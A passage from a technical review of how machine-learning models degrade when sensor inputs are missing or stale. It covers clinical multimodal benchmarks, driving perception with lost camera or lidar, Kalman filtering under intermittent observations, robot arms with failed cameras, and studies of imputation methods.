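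The benchmark removes data in two ways, each at 20% and 50%. In the whole-channel test, each channel (or each of four data streams in one intensive-care dataset) is removed with that probability, but at least one always remains. In the gap test, every time-series channel loses separate blocks, each 5–10% of the recording's length, until it has lost the target percentage. Each experiment was run three times, including those on complete data, for a total of 810 runs.

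The six architectures belong to three families. Channel-independent models process each channel separately before combining the results. Shared-specific models separate what the signals have in common from what is particular to each. Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks and a router that chooses which of them process an input. Averaging the published losses over the nine datasets gives these drops in AUROC:

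| Missing data | Channel-independent | Shared-specific | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole channels, 20% | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Whole channels, 50% | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.068 |
| Gaps, 20% | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Gaps, 50% | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.036 |

In the whole-channel test, the mixture-of-experts family lost the most performance in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and rate. Both exceptions were on WESAD, the dataset on emotional states.

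However, these families are small. The shared-specific family has only one member, ShaSpec, and one of the two channel-independent models, MIRA, also contains a mixture of experts. Zheng and colleagues retrained one model per family at similar sizes on two datasets, and ShaSpec had the highest AUROC in every test with missing data. But its AUROC sometimes fell more than another model's. On WESAD with half the channels missing, it dropped from 0.783 to 0.716, while the AUROC of the mixture-of-experts model Flex-MoE stayed at about 0.68.

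The benchmark does not show clearly whether larger models are more fragile. Zheng and colleagues report two rank correlations between parameter count and robustness, −0.03 and −0.60, which appear to be based on different measures of robustness. Using the averages for the six models, ranking them by how much AUROC they lost gives a correlation close to −0.03, and ranking them by how much they had left gives −0.60. The second figure partly reflects how accurate the models were on complete data. With only six models, even a correlation of −0.60 could easily be chance.

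Losing whole channels did more harm than gaps on seven of the nine datasets. On MIMIC-IV, the intensive-care dataset with four streams, the families lost 0.041 to 0.072 at the 50% rate when whole streams were missing, but only 0.011 to 0.014 with gaps. A missing channel removes the signal entirely, without the readings that remain on either side of a gap. The exceptions were WESAD and Chapman-Shaoxing, one of the ECG datasets. The comparison on WESAD is not quite fair, because the 50% whole-channel test removes at most 37.5% of its data on average, while the gap test removes about 50%. This is because WESAD has only two channels and one must always remain.

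In all these runs, the training and test data had the same kind and rate of missingness. The results therefore apply to a hospital where signals have always been incomplete and the model has learned from such records. They do not show what happens when a model trained on complete signals suddenly loses a lead, the kind of change that reduced BEVFusion's performance to zero.

One smaller experiment comes closer to that situation. Zheng and colleagues trained three models on PTB-XL, the other ECG dataset, fitted a new final layer on complete Chapman-Shaoxing recordings, and removed data only during testing. With half the leads missing, AUROC fell by 0.033 for the channel-independent model CLIMB, 0.014 for ShaSpec and 0.070 for Flex-MoE. These losses are about 1.5 to 2.4 times those in the main runs on the same dataset. The change of dataset may explain some of the difference.

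#### When imputation helped and when it hurt

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether filling in the missing signal helps. They filled in the missing parts of PTB-XL recordings with a diffusion model, which generates a signal by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. They then compared classifiers trained on these recordings with classifiers trained on recordings in which zeros replaced the missing parts.

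When the data had gaps, imputation raised the average AUROC of all three classifiers at both rates, by 0.001 to 0.038. When leads were absent, it lowered the average AUROC in all six comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.028. Flex-MoE at the 50% rate had both the largest gain (from 0.706 to 0.744 with gaps) and the largest loss (from 0.707 to 0.678 with absent leads).

The likely reason is that the diffusion model worked on one lead at a time. It could fill a gap within a lead using the readings on either side. When a whole lead was absent, it had no readings from the patient and could only generate a plausible heartbeat. This also replaced the flat line that the classifier could have used to detect the missing lead. An imputer that used the other eleven leads might do better, since all the leads record the same heart, so the experiment doesn't show that imputing an absent lead is always harmful.

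### Detecting objects with a camera or lidar missing

Early tests of driving systems include *BEVFusion* (2022), which describes a different detector of the same name and simulated missing cameras and objects that returned no lidar points, and *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023), which applied eleven kinds of corruption to seven systems. More recent work also measures the complete loss of a sensor. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, report these mAP scores on nuScenes:

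| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

SB-BEVFusion is trained with both sensors, with the camera alone and with the lidar alone, and it sends whichever features are available through the same later layers. It beats UniBEV except when the lidar is missing. By average mAP alone, UniBEV would be the better choice only if the lidar were missing more than about 17% of the time. A developer might still prefer UniBEV if losing the lidar at speed is the most dangerous fault, because an average over driving time gives little weight to rare emergencies.

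Scores for the same architecture can differ widely between studies. Without lidar, a detector called CMT scored 37.8 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but 0.26 in Li, Ma and Li's *ModalPatch* (2026). One paper reports that lidar was sometimes removed during CMT's training, while the other reports that only camera images were. The two studies therefore probably tested different versions of CMT, and each score applies only to the version tested.

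*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors under 16 kinds of corruption, each at three severities. It measured performance by the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as the position, size and heading of the boxes. Its resilience score is a detector's average NDS under corruption divided by its NDS on clean data. Is-Fusion had the highest clean NDS, at 74.0, but a resilience of only 62.1%. CMT had a clean NDS of 72.9 and a resilience of 67.2%, so its average NDS under corruption was higher, at about 49 compared with 46 for Is-Fusion.

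In the same benchmark, losing some camera views, some camera frames or part of the lidar returns reduced performance only slightly when each fault occurred alone. Performance fell much further when either camera fault occurred together with lost lidar returns.

These combined faults still left some data from both sensors. Li and colleagues went further by dropping camera and lidar frames independently, so that both were sometimes absent at once. At a drop rate of 10%, this happens in 1% of frames, and at 50% it happens in 25%. They also tested an add-on, ModalPatch, which predicts missing features from the previous six frames. The mAP scores were:

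| Detector | No loss | 10% | 30% | 50% | 50% with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 | 48.9 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 | 43.3 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 | 42.9 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 | 45.4 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

When none of the detectors used the add-on, UniBEV was the least accurate with complete data and the most accurate at drop rates of 30% and 50%. With the add-on, the detectors could still find some objects when both sensors were absent, but Li and colleagues illustrate this with example scenes and give no separate score for those frames.

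Independent drops rarely produce long outages. Even at the 50% rate, both sensors are missing throughout a given run of six frames only 1 time in 4,096. In a longer outage, ModalPatch would have to predict from its own earlier predictions, and errors could build up. These results therefore support using it for brief interruptions, but not for long outages such as those caused by a cut cable.

The choice of score changes how serious the loss looks. At the 50% rate, BEVFusion's mAP fell by 60%, but its NDS fell by 30%, from 71.5 to 50.4. NDS measures errors in position and size only for objects the detector found, so missed objects do not affect that part of the score. For a safety assessment, the share of objects missed is more informative, especially for nearby pedestrians and vehicles.

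Two sensors can also fall out of sync while both continue to deliver data. Essl and colleagues tested three levels of timing mismatch between cameras and lidar, and BEVFusion's NDS fell from 70.3 to 62.8, 53.9 and 46.8. A monitor that checks only whether data are arriving would report no fault in any of these cases.

### Sparse lidar

A lidar may return fewer points than the model's designers planned for because some of its lasers have failed or the manufacturer has switched to a cheaper unit. Suppose a lidar spreads 32 beams evenly over a vertical angle of 40 degrees. At 30 metres, neighbouring beams are about 0.7 metres apart, so two or three hit a standing adult. With four beams over the same angle, the spacing is about 7 metres, and the beams miss most adults at that distance.

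When Zhang and colleagues reduced the lidar to four beams, the mAP of CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, fell from 56.3 to 19.7. The mAP of BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, fell from 66.9 to 41.2, so the cameras made up for part of the loss. When the lidar covered only 120 degrees instead of the full circle, BEVFusion scored 20.2, below the 32.6 of the detector that used no lidar.

A model can perform worse with a degraded lidar than with no lidar. In tests by Essl and colleagues, UniBEV had an NDS of 39.8 with the most severe reduction in lidar beams and 42.4 with cameras alone. BEVFusion did better with the sparse lidar (30.5) than with cameras alone (10.7). An assessor should therefore reduce the lidar density in steps and compare each score with the score for no lidar, to find out whether there is a point at which the system should ignore the sensor.

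### What recorded frames cannot show

The driving scores above all come from recordings, in which the next frame is the same whatever the model returns. Such open-loop tests measure how many objects a detector misses, but not what the car would do as a result. Suppose a pedestrian appears in 20 frames taken half a second apart, and the detector misses 10 of them. Its detection rate is 50% whether it misses every other frame or ten in a row. Object-tracking software can probably bridge single-frame gaps, but during ten consecutive misses a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres without registering the pedestrian.

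In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the vehicle, and the movement changes what the sensors record next. A small steering error can grow because it leads to views that were rare in training. Simulators allow such tests without risk, but *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark built from real traffic, acknowledges limits in how realistically other road users interact with the car.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 41 camera and 31 lidar disturbances, including noise, simulated weather and missing lidar beams, to recorded data. They then injected disturbances into a real car's live sensor data as it drove along a public street with a 30 km/h limit. Some camera disturbances that caused only small average errors on the recordings made the steering unstable and led to failures on the road. Lidar disturbances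 reduced the number of detected objects more consistently, but this reduction poorly predicted which disturbances would cause a driving failure. The camera and lidar tests used different driving systems, so the study can't show which sensor matters more.

An input that seems harmless in recordings can also cause a failure by itself. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a driving model that was trained on recordings of human driving and then tested in five simulated scenes. It hit nothing, but in four scenes it left the road within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking control. The developers traced this to the input that records the car's recent rate of turning. In the recordings, this history came from a human driver who corrected each drift, but in simulation it came from the model's own steering, so a slight turn led to more turning. When the developers replayed the data with this history set to zero, the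 planned path stayed within about 2 degrees of straight. The model may drive better without this input, but they have not yet tested that with the model steering.

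## Testing robots and controllers that lose their sensors while acting

In closed-loop operation, small errors can grow even when every sensor works, as they did in the simulated car that steered off the road. Losing a sensor makes this worse, because the machine keeps moving but can't correct its errors until the sensor returns.

Closed-loop operation also means that an assessor has to compare whole episodes with and without a fault, instead of single inputs. Both runs start from the same position, but once the fault begins in one of them, the machine moves differently in each run and its sensors record different things. The test also has to vary when the fault begins and how long it lasts.

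### How fast errors grow during a gap

Some systems amplify small errors. A pole balanced on a cart, for example, falls faster the further it leans. A simple model of such a system is

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where x is the lean, u the controller's command and w a random disturbance. If a is 1.2, an uncorrected lean grows by 20% at every step.

Suppose the controller stops receiving readings and has to predict x from this formula. Its own commands are known, so they add no uncertainty. But each step multiplies the error in its estimate by a, and the variance of that error by a², which is 1.44 here. After ten lost readings in a row, the initial variance has grown by a factor of 1.44¹⁰, or about 38, and the typical error by a factor of about 6. Disturbances add further error.

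Now suppose that each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others, and that each arrival resets the variance to W. The probability that exactly j readings have gone missing since the last arrival is λ(1 − λ)ʲ. Leaving disturbances aside, the variance is then a²ʲW. Averaging over all values of j gives

λW × (1 + a²(1 − λ) + [a²(1 − λ)]² + …).

This sum is finite only if a²(1 − λ) is less than 1, which means

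λ > 1 − 1/a².

Disturbances raise the average variance but do not change the threshold, which is the fraction of readings that must arrive to keep that average from growing without limit. For a = 1.2, the threshold is about 0.31. The average variance is 1.8W when 50% of readings arrive, 5.5W at 35% and 48W at 31%, and it grows without limit at 30%.

*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) analyzes how missing readings affect a Kalman filter, a standard method that tracks a system by predicting its state from a model and correcting the prediction with each reading. If the system is unstable, the filter's expected error can grow without limit when the share of readings that arrive falls below a threshold. For a system with one variable, the threshold is 1 − 1/a², where a is the factor by which the variable grows at each step. One simulated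 system had a growth factor of 1.25 and therefore a threshold of 0.36. Its error grew dramatically when 30% of readings arrived, but not when 40% did. In systems with several variables, a is the largest growth factor, and the formula generally gives only a lower limit for the threshold. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) continued the search for the exact value.

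A controller above the threshold can still be unsafe. If half the readings arrive, at 20 readings a second, about 35 gaps an hour last ten readings or more, and each multiplies the variance by at least 38. A controller below the threshold need not fail constantly. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) points out that the average size of the error has a lower threshold than the average squared error, 1 − 1/a, or about 0.17 in this example. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Kar, Sinopoli and Moura, 2009) shows that the variance settles into a stable distribution as long as some readings arrive, although below the threshold rare, very long gaps make the mean of this distribution infinite. Any test has a finite length, so the average it measures is also finite and may depend mostly on the longest gap that happened to occur. Reporting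 how often the error exceeds what the task can tolerate is more informative.

The theorem assumes a linear system with a known model, Gaussian noise, independent losses and a filter that knows which readings arrived. The independence assumption matters a great deal. In the earlier example of burst loss, 95% of readings arrived, but each burst continued from one reading to the next with probability 0.95. With a = 1.2, the average squared error would be infinite, because 1.2² × 0.95 is greater than 1. To keep it finite, the average burst must be shorter than about 3.3 readings.

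Learned controllers have no such guarantee. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) explains that engineers derive these limits for linear controllers from an explicit mathematical model, which a deep network, as a nonlinear function, does not have. Many learned controllers also receive no signal that a reading is missing, so a network that receives a frozen image processes it as if it were current, while a Kalman filter skips its correction when nothing arrives. Engineers therefore have to test how a learned controller behaves during a gap.

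### Learned controllers on unreliable networks

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, usually in a simulator that delivers every reading instantly. Purves and Liò took controllers trained this way and ran them on one computer, with the simulated system on another. In one task, the controller balanced a pole for up to 500 steps. It averaged 495 steps when everything ran on one machine, but 92 over a poor Wi-Fi connection with delays of about 80 milliseconds and 10% packet loss.

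Lost packets can't explain the whole drop. Over a cable with a 2-millisecond delay and no losses, the controller reached only 288 steps, so running it on separate hardware must have caused much of it. In a second task, where an agent finds a key and opens a door, the success rate fell less steeply, from 94% to 44% over the poor connection. The theory would suggest a smaller drop here, because nothing falls over while the agent waits.

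Training with simulated delays and packet loss raised the pole-balancing result over poor Wi-Fi from 92 to 378 steps. Training on variable delays alone gave 315 steps, training on packet loss alone gave 308, and training on a constant delay gave 275. From these results, Purves and Liò conclude that variable delays and packet loss do more harm than a constant delay. But what appears to be the same constant-delay training gave 218 steps in another of their experiments. This 57-step difference is larger than any difference between the three results, so those differences may be due to chance.

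Talli and colleagues tested 25 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to walking, with bursts of message loss that removed 4.5% or 7.5% of messages on average. A standard controller lost more than 30% of its performance in 10 of the tasks. Their method gives the controller a learned model of how the system responds to commands. When a message fails to arrive, the controller predicts the missing state from its previous estimate and its last command, much as a Kalman filter does. This kept the performance loss below 5% in 9 of those 10 tasks. In three of the other tasks, training failed and the method did badly even with a perfect connection.

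A simpler approach is to repeat the last state received and tell the controller how many steps ago it arrived. *OnDeFog* (Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three simulated running robots, dropping between 0 and 90% of frames. The controller's performance declined more gradually than that of a similar controller without this information. It sometimes performed slightly worse when few frames were missing, probably because it was trained with 50% or 80% of frames hidden.

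### Blackout and freeze in robot arms

Many newer robots act mainly on camera images. A vision-language-action model receives images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns movement commands. Suh and colleagues tested two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T, on a simulated arm with one camera overlooking the scene and another on the wrist. For the physical measurements, the arm attempted ten tasks from 15 starting positions each, for a total of 150 episodes per condition. Each fault affected one camera, began either at the start of the episode or shortly after the gripper closed, and lasted until the episode ended.

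Besides success, they recorded several physical measures. An episode counted as having sustained high force if the contact force stayed above 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms, for at least five steps, or a quarter of a second. They also counted episodes in which the robot moved another object by more than 2 centimetres, and those in which a joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit. For π0.5, the results were as follows, with the last three columns referring to faults from the start:

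| Camera fault | Success, fault from start | Success, fault after gripper closes | Moved another object | Sustained high force | Joint too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene black | 23.3% | 66.0% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 6.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist black | 21.3% | 77.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0% | 69.3% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

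The robot usually failed its task whether its wrist camera went black or froze, so success rates alone don't show how differently the two faults affected force. The black camera never led to sustained high force, while the frozen one did so in more than a third of episodes. GR00T followed the same pattern. It succeeded in 8.0% of episodes with a black camera and 0.0% with a frozen one, and sustained high force occurred in 3.3% and 28.0% of episodes, respectively.

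This is probably because a frozen image never shows the hand getting closer to its target. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of the robot's commands with the direction in a normal run, using a measure that is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. With the wrist camera frozen, π0.5 scored 1.00 during the first second but −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds, so a one-second test would have missed the problem. With the camera black, it still scored 0.74 in that later period. The commands were about equally large under both faults, so the direction of movement probably caused the extra contact.

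The force figures do not translate directly into injuries. They record the largest contact force anywhere on the robot, including between its own parts, but not what it touched. Failed episodes also last longer than successful ones, which leaves more time for a high-force contact. The difference in length hardly affects the comparison between blackout and freeze, because most episodes failed under both.

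Success depended heavily on when the fault began. Freezing either camera from the start was disastrous. When the freeze began after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still succeeded in 69.3% of episodes with a frozen wrist camera, but in only 6.7% with a frozen scene camera. A plausible explanation is that a held object looks much the same in the wrist camera's view wherever the hand goes, whereas the robot needs the scene camera to see where to put the object.

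#### What the sense of position restores

Proprioception is the robot's sense of its own position, which in these simulations means the location and angle of the hand and the opening of the fingers. Suh and colleagues trained each model once with this input and once without it. With a black wrist camera, π0.5's success rate was 21.3% with proprioception and zero without it. When the camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped an object in 4.0% of episodes with proprioception and 28.7% without. When the camera froze instead, the model without proprioception dropped an object in 6.7% of episodes, so a blackout can be more dangerous than a frozen image for a robot carrying something fragile.

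To find out which visual information proprioception can replace, the researchers erased parts of one camera's picture. When they erased the arm and the palm of the gripper from the scene view, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without proprioception and 63.3% with it. When they erased the objects from the wrist view, it succeeded in 2.7% of episodes with or without proprioception, although the scene camera still showed the objects. Proprioception can thus partly replace a view of the robot, but not a close view of the object the robot has to grasp.

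Proprioception does not always reduce harm. With the wrist camera frozen from the start, π0.5 touched something other than its target in 19.5% of time steps with proprioception and 12.6% without it. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may not recur if training is repeated.

#### Trials on a real arm

The researchers then tested π0.5 with and without proprioception on a real WidowX arm, running each version ten times under each of five camera conditions, for 100 trials in total. The version with proprioception produced the block-in-bowl results given earlier, nine successes in ten with a black scene camera and five in ten with a frozen one. The version without it failed all 20 trials under those two faults. Even the version with proprioception failed every trial under either wrist-camera fault.

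The simulation correctly predicted the importance of the wrist camera, but not the success rates. With a black scene camera, the simulated robot succeeded 23.3% of the time, far below the real arm's nine in ten. The real arm also did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when an image froze, whereas the simulated arm did. This may be because the real arm's control software capped the size of each movement and kept the joints within set bounds. If so, a simple limiter outside the model removed part of the danger, and a test should include any such limiter that the finished robot will have.

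#### Remedies that increased success and contact together

Suh and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first blacked out one camera in 20% of the training examples. For π0.5 with proprioception, this raised the success rate from 22% to 94% when the scene camera was blacked out, and from 2.7% to 53% when it was frozen, although the training had included no frozen images.

Without proprioception, the side effects were larger. Training with wrist blackouts raised success from zero to 56% when the wrist camera was blacked out. It also raised the share of time steps in which the robot touched something other than its target from 0.4% to 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for a robot with working cameras. With a frozen wrist camera, success stayed at zero while unwanted contact rose from 5.9% to 10.0% of steps, so the training probably made the robot more dangerous under that fault.

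The second remedy, which needs no retraining, replaces a failed camera's features with their average over normal images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also doubled the share of episodes in which the robot disturbed other objects, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black image had made the robot move less, while the average features may have looked like a valid view it could act on.

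When images were frozen from the start, the same replacement increased success and reduced disturbance. But when the wrist camera failed around the time of grasping, the replacement lowered success from 76.7% to 50.7% for a blackout and from 68.7% to 47.3% for a freeze. An assessor therefore has to repeat the physical measurements for every remedy under each fault, with the fault starting at several different times.

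### Old and missing views in other models

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covers more models but measures only success. It tests six of them on 40 simulated tasks. Three are vision-language-action models, and three are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop. A stale view in this benchmark is delayed, frozen or a replay of earlier images, and the scores average over these cases. The success rates of three of the models show how much the importance of each camera can vary:

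| Model | Both views current | Scene view stale | Wrist view stale | Scene view only | Wrist view only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 21.4% | 19.7% | 2.2% | 43.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 55.8% | 13.3% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 35.0% | 0.9% |

With only the wrist camera, π0.5 completed 43% of its attempts, while LaWAM completed fewer than 1%. Anyone replacing one model with the other on the same robot would have to reconsider which camera needs a backup.

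Short interruptions reduced success much less than losing a view for the whole episode. The six models succeeded in 68% to 86% of attempts when the images were black or noisy for only part of an episode, compared with 10% to 29% when one view was missing throughout. Interruptions during the grasp itself mattered less than those while the robot was reaching for the object or carrying it.

The benchmark also includes 200 trials on a real Franka arm, with two models, two tasks and ten trials per condition. When the scene camera showed only black, π0.5 succeeded in none of ten trials on one task and one of ten on the other. Suh and colleagues' arm, also using π0.5, succeeded nine times out of ten under the same kind of fault. The robots, tasks and training data differed, and proprioception may have contributed to the gap, since Suh and colleagues' arm always failed without it. Neither result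 is a safe basis for predicting how a third robot would behave.

When the scene image lagged by one planning cycle, π0.5's success in picking up an object and placing it elsewhere fell from ten out of ten trials to two. With the same lag, it still succeeded in every trial of a shorter task, moving a box from one side to the other.

### What to do until the sensor returns

The software has to send some command during a gap, even if that command is zero. Suppose the system from the beginning of this section, with a = 1.2, loses three readings in a row and should stay at position 0. In the first case below, the controller has just sent −1.2 to bring the position from 1 back to 0. In the second, it has been sending −0.5 at every step to balance a steady wind that pushes with 0.5. In the third, that wind drops as the gap begins. The table gives the position after the three steps:

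| Command during the gap | After a correction | Steady wind | Wind drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Last command again | −4.37 | 0 | −1.82 |
| Stored plan | 0 | 0 | −1.82 |

Repeating the last command works when the load is steady but is dangerous during a correction. A car that loses its camera while steering back into its lane would keep turning and leave the lane on the other side. The danger also depends on whether the command sets a position or a speed. Suh and colleagues' real arm receives target positions for its joints, so repeating the last command holds it still. If the command were instead a speed of 0.2 metres per second, repeating it through a two-second gap would move the arm 40 centimetres.

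Sending a command of zero does not always keep a robot still. A drone whose motors receive zero thrust falls, and a walking robot needs working sensors to stay upright. A robot arm on a table can usually hold its position because its joints have their own sensors. But holding is dangerous if the arm is pressing against someone when the gap in the data begins, since the pressure continues. Standing still is also dangerous for a car on a motorway.

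Holding still can also make a robot fail its task. Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control*, randomly withheld observations from simulated robots in ten difficult tasks. One controller, which plans only a few steps ahead, held its position until the next observation arrived. Its average success rate was 20.5%, compared with about 49% when it received every observation. Another version plans the whole task at the start, revises the plan with each new observation and keeps following it during gaps. It succeeded in 52.5% of attempts, compared with 56.3% without gaps. Some of the difference may come from how the short-range controller handles the unchanging scene it sees after a pause, so the result does not show that holding still always reduces success this much.

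Continuing a stored plan is dangerous when the surroundings change. Zhuang and colleagues also tested five tasks in which a target or an obstacle kept moving. A robot that followed its original plan without looking again succeeded in 10% of attempts, while a version that revised its plan succeeded in 43.6%. They did not combine moving objects with missing observations. During a long gap in observations, however, the second robot would also be following an old plan, which would not account for a person walking into its path.

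Some models can replace missing images with their own predictions. In *LIBERO-VPro*, LingBot-VA received one real image at the start of each task and then only images it had predicted. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8% overall, and to 22% on the set of longest tasks, because errors accumulated. Success was lower still, at 13.3%, when the model received a current scene view and a stale wrist view that it processed as current.

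A stored plan or a prediction therefore needs a time limit. In the linear example, suppose the controller's estimate is typically off by 1 millimetre when the gap begins and the task allows an error of up to 5 millimetres. Even without disturbances, the error reaches 4.3 millimetres after eight steps and 5.2 after nine, so at 20 steps a second the plan is usable for 0.4 seconds. For a learned controller, the assessor has to find the limit by experiment, lengthening the gap until success falls or unwanted contact rises. The assessor also has to repeat the test with objects that move during the gap.

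## Choosing a way to make the model tolerate gaps

A robot that follows a stored plan can often do without a sensor for less than a second. To get through longer gaps, the model has to work without the missing input or get the same information from another source. The common remedies differ mainly in what they need at the moment of prediction:

| Remedy | Needed during a gap | Main cost | Typical failure |
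|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fill | one stored number per input | almost none | the model was trained without the filler and treats it as a measurement |
| Model-based imputation | a fitted imputer and the related inputs | a second model to run and maintain | the related inputs are missing too |
| Multiple imputation | an imputer that draws several values, and a prediction for each | computing time | the imputer needs the outcome, which nobody knows yet |
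| Missingness indicators | a correct record of what is absent | up to twice as many inputs | the reasons for absence change |
| Native handling in trees | a correctly coded empty value | almost none | the input was never missing in training |
| One submodel per pattern | a stored model for each pattern | up to 2ᵈ models for d inputs | rare patterns have too few training cases |
| Training with dropped inputs | the same signal for absence as in training | longer training, sometimes lower accuracy on complete inputs | real gaps differ from the simulated ones |
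| Avoiding unreliable inputs | nothing | some useful information | a reliable input becomes unreliable |
| Another sensor | a working second source | hardware and upkeep | both sources fail together |

Model-based imputation usually fills a gap with one best guess, for example from a regression on the other inputs. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for the gap, runs the model on each, and averages the predictions. The difference matters when the outcome depends nonlinearly on an input. In the earlier example, where the outcome was X₁² + X₂², filling in the expected value of X₂ made the prediction 0.36 too low. Averaging over many draws removes this bias if the imputer is correct.

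Developers can fit a submodel, such as one for patients without a blood test, either to those patients alone, which makes it pattern-aware, or to all patients, ignoring any blood test results, which makes it values-only. Fitting to all patients provides more data and makes the submodel less vulnerable to a missingness shift, and sometimes it is the only option. In the records of 6,600 lung operations that Tsvetanova and colleagues used, only six patients had no recorded sex, far too few to fit a submodel to those patients alone.

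An input can also be partly known, as when a reading is an hour old or comes from a poor sensor. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, give a neural network an estimate together with a confidence α between 0 and 1. The network receives

h = α·e(v) + (1 − α)·b,

where e(v) is its internal code for the estimate v, and b is a learned code for "not observed". For numbers, they derive α = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of the true value and σ² that of the estimate's error, both on the scale of the internal code. If τ² is 1 and σ² is 0.25, α is 0.8. A worthless guess has an α of zero, so it has the same effect as no value at all. In tests on eleven datasets with nine architectures, a single model trained at varying confidence levels remained competitive without estimates and improved as the estimates became more reliable. A system could lower α as its last reading ages.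 The method also has a separate code for "not applicable", such as the time since the last contact for a customer nobody has ever contacted.

### The small gain from better imputation

Many teams respond to missing values by looking for a more accurate imputer. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024, last revised 2025) measured how much this improves predictions. They took 19 datasets with numerical inputs and a numerical outcome, and deleted 20% or 50% of the input values completely at random. Random gaps are the easiest to fill, so the benefit should be close to the most that imputation can offer.

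The study compared four imputers. The first filled in the mean, the second used linear regressions on the other inputs, and the third, missForest, used random forests on the other inputs. The fourth calculated the expected value from the other inputs, assuming that all inputs followed a joint normal distribution. Each imputer was combined with three predictors: a simple neural network, the SAINT network and XGBoost. Running each combination with and without missingness indicators made 24 pipelines, and SAINT and XGBoost with their native handling of missing values added two more. The study ran each pipeline on ten random splits of every dataset and fitted the imputer only to the training data.

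They scored both imputation and prediction by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a method that always returns the mean. For each dataset and predictor, they then fitted a line to measure how much prediction R² rose with imputation R². The slope rarely exceeded 0.1, and for XGBoost it averaged about 0.025 or less. With half the values missing, the best imputer's R² was about 0.3 higher than that of mean imputation. For XGBoost, this improvement would raise prediction R² by only about 0.3 × 0.025, or 0.0075.

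No pipeline was best on every dataset. XGBoost with missForest and indicators was among the strongest, but it came first on only 4 of the 19 datasets. MissForest also took about 100 times as long as the imputer based on the normal distribution, which was the most accurate of the four imputers when half the values were missing.

Indicators of missing values generally improved predictions, even though the gaps were random and carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that the best prediction function jumps at filled-in values, and that an indicator makes these jumps easier to learn. They also shuffled the indicators within each case, which kept the number of gaps but changed their positions. The shuffled indicators made the neural networks' predictions worse and left XGBoost's performance unchanged, so the benefit came from knowing which values were missing.

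When the experiments were repeated with values missing not at random (MNAR), better imputation helped even less. Without missingness indicators, it lowered the average accuracy of XGBoost and SAINT, probably because a model can detect values filled in with the mean but can't distinguish good estimates from measurements.

These results give little reason to spend months on a better imputer for a strong predictor trained on data with similar gaps. The study did not cover categorical inputs or test whether averaging over several imputations would help more than using just one.

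### When imputation does matter

Imputation matters more for predictors that can't adjust to crudely filled-in values. On a bike-sharing demand dataset with half the values missing, the slope relating imputation quality to prediction quality was 0.23 for the simple neural network without missingness indicators and −0.01 with them. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux replaced the real outcomes with linear functions of the inputs, better imputation improved predictions more reliably. Many clinical models are logistic regressions, whose weights cannot change when a value is missing, so they should benefit more from good imputation than XGBoost does.

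It can also matter when far more values are missing in use than in training. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, tested this on 36 classification datasets. Their method starts from an ordinary imputation, and a network learns to correct it in whatever way improves the classification, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting value. They compared its accuracy with that of the best conventional imputer in each case:

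| Missing in training | Missing in use | Average change in accuracy | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 points | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 points | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 points | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 points | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 points | 82% |

Salvador and colleagues attribute the gains to the size of the change between training and use, but how much is missing in use seems to matter more. The missing rate rises by 20 points both from 10% to 30% and from 30% to 50%, yet the method lost in one case and won clearly in the other. The type of gap also mattered. When the mechanism changed but the rate did not, the method tended to win if values in use were MNAR and lose if they were missing at random (MAR).

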